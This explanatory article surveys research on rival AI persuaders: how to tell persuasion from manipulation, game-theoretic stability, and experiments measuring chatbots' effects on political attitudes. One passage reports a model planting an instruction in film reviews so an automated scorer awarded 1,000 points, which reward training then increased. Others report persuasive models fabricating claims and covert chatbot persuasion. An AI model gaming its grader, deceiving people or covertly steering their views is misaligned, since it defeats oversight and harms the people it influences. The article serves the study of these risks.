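# Competing AI persuaders: how they influence people, and whether the competition is stable

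## What competing persuaders are, and three meanings of stability

Competing AI persuaders are AI systems that rival parties use to move the same people towards opposite conclusions. A persuader is any person or software that tries to shift a belief or decision towards a chosen position, and its target is the person or AI agent it tries to influence. Advertisers, governments and political campaigns have long competed to persuade the same people. Language models let them do this through conversation, with one program able to answer the individual objections of thousands of people on the same day. Research on the subject draws on psychology, political science, game theory and the study of social networks. Much of it is relevant to whether the competition settles down, and into what state.

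### A voter and three agents

Suppose a voter is undecided about a ballot measure that would raise the city's sales tax to pay for a larger bus network. She would support it if she believed the buses would shorten the average commute. The Yes and No campaigns each run an AI agent that texts her arguments for their side. A third program, called a defensive agent, runs on her phone and works for her. It reads what the campaigns send and flags claims that look false or tactics that look unfair.

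Most of the arrangement already exists. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages in the 2026 US midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents. Campaigns supply the material (websites, speeches, press releases), and one vendor's founder says its agent will discuss nothing else. Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

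Voters also use chatbots, though these are general assistants, not tools built to guard against persuasion. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. Campaigns also try to get information to these chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that a candidate for a transit board near Denver arranged for profiles of himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia, because chatbots had no information about the race. The profiles helped every candidate, but a campaign could try the same method to bias chatbots' answers in its favor.

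### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term excludes coercion, such as a threat of bodily harm, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Within persuasion, the paper distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation.

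They call an AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

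The Yes agent uses rational persuasion if it gives the voter a sound estimate of commuting times and explains where the estimate comes from. If it invents the estimate, it deceives her. If it tells her that all her neighbours support the measure and that she will be the odd one out, it manipulates her through pressure to conform, possibly without saying anything false.

Most cases are less clear than these. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. They also accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, which makes the distinction harder to draw. A voter on a tight budget has reason to worry about a sales tax, and an agent does not manipulate her merely by bringing up that worry.

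Selective use of facts is even harder to judge. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, but an agent can cherry-pick using only true sentences. Nobody can detect this from the message alone, because they would have to know what the agent left out.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, but some philosophers dispute that it has to be, so secrecy is not a reliable test either. Harm is also an unreliable test, because honest reasons can lead to bad results. For example, a parent who is rationally persuaded to serve a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore distinguishes the two by process. It says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny, whereas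 manipulation undermines that scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious in practice. A defensive agent that flags "manipulation" still has to apply some rule, and reasonable people will disagree with whichever rule its makers choose.

### How to describe a change of mind

The voter's prior belief is how confident she is, before receiving any message, that the buses would shorten commutes. Her posterior belief is how confident she is after taking the message into account.

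Suppose that her prior is 50%, and the Yes agent shows her a study that found shorter commutes. Suppose also that a study of this kind would give that result 80% of the time if the buses really help and 40% of the time if they do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then gives a posterior of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. (The prior drops out of the formula because both possibilities started equal.)

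Now suppose the agent has five independent studies and shows her the most favourable. At least one of the five would look favourable over 99.9% of the time if the buses help, and about 92% of the time if they do not, so the same study should now move her from 50% to only 52%. If she does not know about the other four, she will still move to 67%, even though the agent has told her nothing false.

Experimenters cannot observe confidence directly, so they commonly ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and compare the average with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the group that had one averages 56, the attitude shift is 6 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that 6% of people changed their vote.

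Lin's research team ran an experiment close to the voter's situation, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. It had 500 participants, according to Scientific American. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and support among proponents fell considerably when it argued against. The bus voter hears both sides, so we can't assume either result applies to her.

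Some studies report shifts in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. In a group with a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. In a group that agrees more closely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same shift is 0.5 standard deviations. Comparing a shift in points with one in standard deviations therefore requires knowing the group's standard deviation.

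### Three things "stable" can mean

*Strategic stability* means that the campaigns' strategies settle at an equilibrium instead of escalating or cycling. At an equilibrium, no campaign can gain by changing only its own strategy.

*Stability of beliefs* means that voters' opinions settle, and that a small change in the persuaders' effort changes those opinions only slightly.

*Social stability* means that people's beliefs keep tracking the evidence and that collective decisions do not simply follow whoever has the strongest persuader.

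A contest can have the first two and lack the last. Suppose that the city has commissioned a study of the bus network which both campaigns have read and the voters cannot check. Each campaign's agent either reports what the study found or always claims the finding that suits its own side. If both agents say that commutes will get shorter, 60% of people vote Yes. If both say that they will not, 40% do. If the agents contradict each other, the vote splits evenly. (All the numbers are invented.)

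| What the agents do | Yes vote if the study found shorter commutes | Yes vote if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the finding | 60% | 40% |
| Only the Yes agent misleads | 60% | 50% |
| Only the No agent misleads | 50% | 40% |
| Both mislead | 50% | 50% |

If both campaigns start out honest, each can gain by denying findings that hurt it. The No campaign can cut the Yes vote from 60% to 50% by denying a favourable study, and the Yes campaign can raise it from 40% to 50% by denying an unfavourable one. Once both do this, the bottom row is an equilibrium because neither campaign can gain by stopping alone. A No campaign that admitted a favourable finding, for example, would raise the Yes vote by ten points.

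Opinion is steady there as well. Voters hear the same two claims whatever the study found, so they learn nothing and their posterior equals their prior. But the vote no longer depends on anything about the buses. Even the agent whose claim is true misleads people, because it presents as a finding a claim it would have made anyway. And if voters find the Yes agent slightly more convincing, so that the conflicting claims lead to 52% instead of 50%, the measure passes whether or not it works.

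The result depends on voters being unable to check claims. Suppose instead that their defensive agents catch a false claim with probability *p*, and that voters punish the campaign responsible. If the No agent is caught denying a favourable finding, the Yes vote rises to 65%. The No campaign then faces an expected Yes vote of 50 + 15*p* per cent if it lies and 60% if it is honest, so lying helps it only when *p* is below two thirds. The same threshold applies to the Yes campaign. Above it, honesty by both campaigns is an equilibrium, although their aims have not changed.

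One kind of stability can also exist without another. Two campaigns might rewrite their scripts every week in response to each other and never settle, while average opinion hardly moves because the changes offset. Or both might keep their strategies fixed while opinion in a tightly connected town is so close to a tipping point that a little extra advertising would swing it. Opinion can also be extremely stable because people have stopped listening to anyone outside their own group, and the earliest of the warnings below is largely about this.

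### Where the worry came from

Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, set out the concern. She argued that ideologies already compete, and that those that encourage their followers to spread them tend to grow. This process is limited because ideas do better if they are roughly true, and because people pass them on unreliably, even to their own children. Highly persuasive AI would weaken both limits. People would then have reason to shut out content from other camps, for fear that a rival's AI would manipulate them, and the result might be stable authoritarianism or isolated groups with little ability to cooperate.

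Barnes recommended defensive agents that filter out manipulative content, but protective filters also appear in her pessimistic scenario, where people need them to stay sane and the different camps lose contact with one another.

She was far from certain of any of this, because people ought to have evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers and political canvassing had shown small effects. She put the chance of "highly competent persuasion" arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning at 15%, and called her figures "very made-up numbers". She gave 30% each to companion and assistant programs that influence people through months of contact, because she thought the main limit on existing persuasion was the supply of personal attention.

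In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside put more weight on who would hold the new power. They expected it to shift towards those with money, personal data, AI expertise and few regulatory constraints. They also feared that the spread of a belief would depend less on its truth, since an AI could quickly produce an elaborate story to explain away any inconsistency. Their definition of AI persuasion does not require intent, so it includes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant it to convince him. They suggested several possible responses, including an AI that warns the reader when another AI uses deceptive language, much like the program on the voter's phone, but they thought no available response would be foolproof.

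Neither work analysed in detail what happens when many adaptive agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, examined this question for AI agents in general, with persuasion as one case among many. Two of the seven risk factors it identifies are directly relevant to rival persuaders.

One is selection pressure, meaning the forces that determine which traits survive. These forces are training and the choices developers and users make about which systems to keep. Agents selected for beating their rivals may become deceptive or aggressive even if nobody asked for that. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on how a reward can favour attacks on the judge. They trained a small language model on texts about how to trick such models, then asked it to write film reviews for another model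 to score from 0 to 10. About 4% of the time, it included an instruction that made the scorer award 1,000. It never did this when told that a human would do the scoring. Further training, with the score as the reward, quickly made the attempts more frequent. The setup primed the model to cheat, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often other systems would do so. But a defensive agent is also an automated judge, and persuaders that adapt to it have a similar incentive to trick it.

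Selection can affect AI systems differently. Hammond and colleagues also cite work by Vallinder and Hughes, who let successful strategies pass from one generation of AI agents to the next in a game that rewards cooperation. Agents built on Claude kept cooperating at rates of around 80 to 90%, while those built on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined.

The other factor is destabilising dynamics. Hammond and colleagues argue that looking only for equilibria can miss what happens while agents are adapting to one another. Their strategies may reinforce each other, cycle, become chaotic or change abruptly after a small disturbance. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy, yet automated bidders that learn from experience can fail to settle on it. Similarly, even if an honest equilibrium existed between the two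 bus campaigns, their agents might not find it.

Hammond and colleagues add that stronger or more numerous agents might more easily persuade and exploit weaker ones, a problem they call agentic inequality. In February 2025 they judged that most of the risks they described had not yet emerged. Researchers had studied the unstable dynamics mainly in small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in the most advanced AI systems of the time.

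## How strongly an AI moves one person in conversation

Competition between AI persuaders matters only if a single persuader can change someone's mind. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly using the same basic experimental design.

### A standard experiment, step by step

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They later revised the paper to add a follow-up survey.

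The researchers recruited participants online and paid them about £12 an hour. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant first answered three questions about a UK policy on a 0 to 100 scale. Software then randomly assigned the participant to an AI that argued for a position on the policy, a human who argued for the same position, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The pair exchanged text messages, typically for six turns over 14 minutes, and the participant wasn't told whether the partner was human. Afterwards the participant answered the three questions again.

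The people who had the neutral chat were the control group. People were assigned at random, so the groups differed only by chance beforehand. Answers can change when people see the same question twice or spend 15 minutes typing to a stranger, and comparing the groups removes that effect. The researchers also adjusted for each person's starting attitude and the policy under discussion, which makes the estimate more precise.

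Dropout can bias such a comparison, because people who find a persuader irritating may be the most likely to leave. About 5% of participants left after being matched with a partner, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate was lower in AI conversations than in human ones. The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have inflated the AI's lead, and the AI was still ahead after allowing for it.

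### AI against skilled humans

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by supplying information. Their human competitors ranged from ordinary survey workers to world debating champions. To find talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions by vote, and every other group argued for the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

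| Human persuaders | Help and incentives | Attitude shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | Prizes up to £1,000, a bonus per conversation, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | The same prizes and bonus, choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
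| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of humans.

An average can hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies. Its lead was largest among people who disagreed most at the start, though people who already agreed had less room to move.

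People can give a higher rating on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the last study measured donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had found that the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. For the donation study, the researchers therefore told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to concentrate on concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity.

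People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The sums were small, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or physical presence in a text chat. But the result is strong evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond rating scales to what people do.

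### Why the AI did better

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back and giving 43 of them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

The debaters learned something from this. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, though, which is within the range of chance. The AI's lead went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same study, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three studies.)

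Making the AI write shorter, slower messages worked much better. In the first study, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

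The researchers favour the quantity of information as the explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in effect between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the fall in how well understood they felt.

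The researchers randomly assigned the limit on length and speed, so the limit must have caused the loss of persuasive power. But it changed length and speed together, and a longer message contains more of everything, including examples and answers to objections. The evidence that claims in particular persuade people is a correlation, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The data also don't show why claims would help. Each one might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a given person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

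If people respond to how many claims they hear, they are easy to mislead. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. In the example of the two bus campaigns, lying stopped being an advantage only when the voter's side caught more than two thirds of false claims. These participants had no defensive agent and seem to have caught far fewer.

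### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg had already studied what makes one AI more persuasive than another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three British experiments with 19 language models, 707 political issues and about 91,000 conversations. The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text), the instructions in its prompt, and the information it had about the person.

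Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attribute to changes in post-training.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using over 56,000 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn the persuader drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for the open models to which the researchers had given only ordinary chat training, but just 0.8 for models that companies had already post-trained. It made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could run such a small model, and a company's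 safeguards on its own largest models would not stop that group.

The most effective of eight sets of instructions told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It added a little over two points compared with simply asking the model to persuade.

Personal data mattered least, adding an average of 0.43 points. Earlier experiments had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each reader so it could tailor a political message. The tailored messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from either tailoring or interaction, though in the larger British experiments a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single written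 message.

Burtell and Woodside worried early on that personal data would be among the things that give some persuaders power over others. Experiments so far weaken that worry, because a good general argument does almost as well as one fitted to the individual. However, these experiments took place in single sittings, so none tested months of contact with an AI, which Barnes thought was the most likely route to influence.

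### More persuasive, less accurate

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims from the British conversations as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than its predecessor, made accurate claims about 13 percentage points less often. When the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered accuracy, but only by about 2 points.

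*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that an AI with every setting at its most persuasive would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average AI in the experiments. Among people who disagreed at the start, the shift would be 26.5 points. This AI would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average AI, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

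The researchers found little sign that lies persuade better than the truth. When they told one large model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Another form of post-training, in which models imitated successful conversations, made them more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. David Rand, a senior member of the team, offers the simpler explanation that a model under pressure to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

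False claims therefore look more like a by-product of persuasiveness than its cause. A campaign that tested several agents and kept the one that persuaded the most people could still end up with a less accurate agent, without anyone wanting it to lie. But the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

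### Voters in three national elections

Most people know more about a presidential candidate than about the average policy question, and their views of a candidate may be harder to change. Lin's research team, which also ran the ballot-measure experiment on psychedelics, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the method. Participants said which of the two leading candidates they preferred, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

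According to Waldron, among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about 10 points. They had less effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot promoted.

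These are large effects by the standards of political advertising. The 3.9-point effect is roughly four times that of video ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 US elections. Rand also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. He told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that about one in 25 Americans and about one in ten Canadians and Poles switched. He added that these were stated intentions, not actual votes.

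Nobody has shown why the effect was so much smaller in the United States. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. The ballot measure fits that explanation, since few people have firm views on psychedelics policy. Scientific American's report that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade fits it too. However, people's views on policy questions seem to be easier to influence by any method. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points for the psychedelics measure, and about 4.5 points for a professional video advertisement on a policy issue. The bus measure on the voter's ballot is probably more like these cases than like a presidential election.

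Facts mattered here as well, since chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Rand thinks this is because the models reproduce patterns in their training data, where right-leaning material tends to be less accurate. Whatever the cause, rival campaigns that use the same model with the same instructions may not get equally truthful agents.

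In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and that many other messages compete for their attention. Most voters would never start the kind of conversation that paid participants completed, so effects in ordinary use are likely to be weaker. Each participant also talked to only one side's chatbot.

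### Chatbots against campaign videos

AI does not always persuade better than existing methods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos of people making the case. In their first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the video, a teacher talked for three minutes about his students who could not afford college. The chatbot and the video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points.

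The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people. The advertisements did slightly better on a finer measure, a five-point scale of agreement.

Three members of that team soon got a different result. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer models in August 2025. On tuition fees the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against an increase, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker, because a fault left the video blank and the researchers had to borrow a figure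 from the earlier study and adjust it for differences between the participants. (All these figures count people who crossed the line into support, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.)

Another experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models but did not include video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude had also come first in August. The overall November figures have wide margins of error because the effects varied so much between issues and sides, so the exact gaps between models mean little.

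The later pair of experiments used newer models and different prompts from the earlier pair. The early prompts drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and told the chatbot to build rapport, show vulnerability and use simple language. The later prompts either just asked it to persuade or told it to use information. The chatbots also wrote more in the later experiments, with a median of 614 to 757 words per conversation, compared with 258 to 281 in the early ones.

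The difference in length may explain much of the improvement. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a coached debater wrote about 280 words in a typical conversation, and the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900. The early chatbots thus wrote about as much as a human debater would have, and they did about as well as the humans in the videos. The information explanation would predict this, but the changes in models and prompts could also account for some or all of the improvement.

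Other results from the 2026 experiments fit that explanation less well. The instruction to use information, copied word for word from the earlier British study, gave no overall advantage. GPT-5 raised support by 20.4 percentage points when the researchers simply asked it to persuade, and by 11.0 when they told it to use information. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August. Claude and Grok did somewhat better with the instruction, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

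Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of explicit sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how much people changed their views. However, the researchers did not count claims, so a chatbot could have offered many facts without naming a source. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest relationship with changes in people's views. They may not have caused those changes, because a chatbot may wait to suggest a phone call until the other person is already being persuaded.

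Together, the experiments support a modest version of the information explanation. An AI has an advantage because it can write a lot quickly, but telling it to cite more evidence does not reliably make it more persuasive and may make it less so.

### How much of the effect lasts

Most of these figures are for attitudes measured a minute or two after the conversation. About a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the British experiments of 2025, the share was between 36 and 42%. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. The effect of the teacher's video lasted just as well, which suggests that the durability had little to do with AI.

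Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026. The 2,782 who answered questions about attitudes had taken part five to ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also offered people from the donation study a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of the bonus people gave.

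Since some of the effect lasted so long, participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the effect had faded, so a campaign that held one conversation with each voter in spring would have little influence on an autumn election. A campaign can text the same voter many times, though, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

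## Why large effects in experiments may shrink in public life

The researchers paid their participants, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its agent without being paid. Its total influence therefore depends on how many people it reaches, how often it reaches them, and how much each conversation persuades them.

### From one conversation to an electorate

The number of votes a campaign gains is roughly the product of four quantities: the number of people it contacts, the share who engage, the share of those who change their minds, and the share of changes that last until the vote. Experiments mostly measure how many people change their minds, and keep engagement close to 100%. Engagement is far lower in real campaigns. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and that about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation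 with his AI agent. The firm that sent over 3 million texts got about one conversation for every 85 texts.

Suppose the Yes campaign for the bus measure texts all 100,000 voters in the city, and 1.7% of them, or 1,700 people, talk to its agent. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, recent chatbots persuaded very roughly 15 in every 100 people, so the agent would persuade about 255 voters to support the measure. If a third of the effect lasts until the vote, the campaign gains about 85 votes, less than 0.1% of the city's voters. If all 100,000 voters had talked to the agent, as participants in an experiment do, the campaign would have gained about 5,000 votes.

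Exposure and persuasiveness count equally in this calculation, since doubling either one doubles the result. But exposure has far more room to grow. Suppose half of the 1,700 people who reply already support the measure. A perfect agent that converted all the others would gain 283 lasting votes. The ordinary agent would gain 500 if it could get 10% of voters to reply. (The two are not entirely separate, because people may reply more often to an agent they enjoy talking to.)

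Repetition helps less if effects fade quickly. Suppose a third of a conversation's effect remains after a month, and each further conversation adds as much as the first. Monthly conversations with the agent would then build up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., or 1.5 times the effect of a single conversation. Weekly conversations would build up to more than four times the effect, if it fades at a constant rate. In practice, the agent would probably run out of new arguments, and few voters want to discuss a sales tax with a campaign every week.

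Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. They simulated a real campaign, counting both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. The chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign videos, so newer ones might persuade voters for even less.

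However, a low price does little for a campaign that has run out of people who reply. If a text costs five cents (an invented price), the bus campaign spends $5,000 on its 85 votes, or $59 each. It can't spend $500,000 to get 8,500 votes, because the city has no more voters to text. For this reason, Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the difficult part.

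People may also trust a chatbot less in public life than in an experiment. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to evaluate campaign outreach, and reports that they rated it lower if it tried to persuade and lower if it used AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Messages that portrayed the chatbot as politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Accusing a rival campaign's chatbot of bias is therefore an easy way to weaken it, and might work even if the accusation is false.

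### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

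Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

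This is the best available evidence that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use. Both figures come from the same experiment, so an unusual topic or unusual participants can't explain the gap. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them before any statistical adjustment. The experiment therefore rules out a covert effect nearly as large as that of the open conversation, but it can't measure a very small one precisely.

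The result doesn't mean that a covert argument is only a tenth as convincing as an open one, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Someone who mentioned the policy twice in eight weeks would have heard two short arguments, and the effect of the first might have worn off by the end. A chatbot that steered conversations towards politics would have had more chances to persuade, though users might have noticed.

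A small effect can add up if the persuader reaches everyone. Suppose open conversations win over 21% of the people who have them, but only 1.7% of voters agree to have one. The campaign then gains about 0.36 votes for every hundred voters it contacts. Covertly shifting one vote in a hundred among all users of a popular chatbot would gain nearly three times as many votes per hundred people. Ordinary campaigns don't have that access, but the company that runs the chatbot does, and so would anyone who managed to tamper with it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that companies have growing economic incentives to build commercial influence into chatbots.

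Kalla tested one policy and one chatbot, and users had not formed the kind of relationship with it that people have with AI companions. A four-week trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), comes closer to that situation. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some of them about personal matters, and AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. But the trial was about emotional support, so it is still unknown whether people would also adopt a companion's politics.

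Kalla's chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas commercial chatbots may lean towards them. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit in which Princeton researchers had 167 people in five states with close Senate races ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions after the midterms. When ChatGPT had access to its memory of the user, its answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations. This could be chance, although an audit of 160 users before the election also found such a lean. ChatGPT rarely gave direct voting advice. When people asked whom they should have voted for given their priorities, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election.

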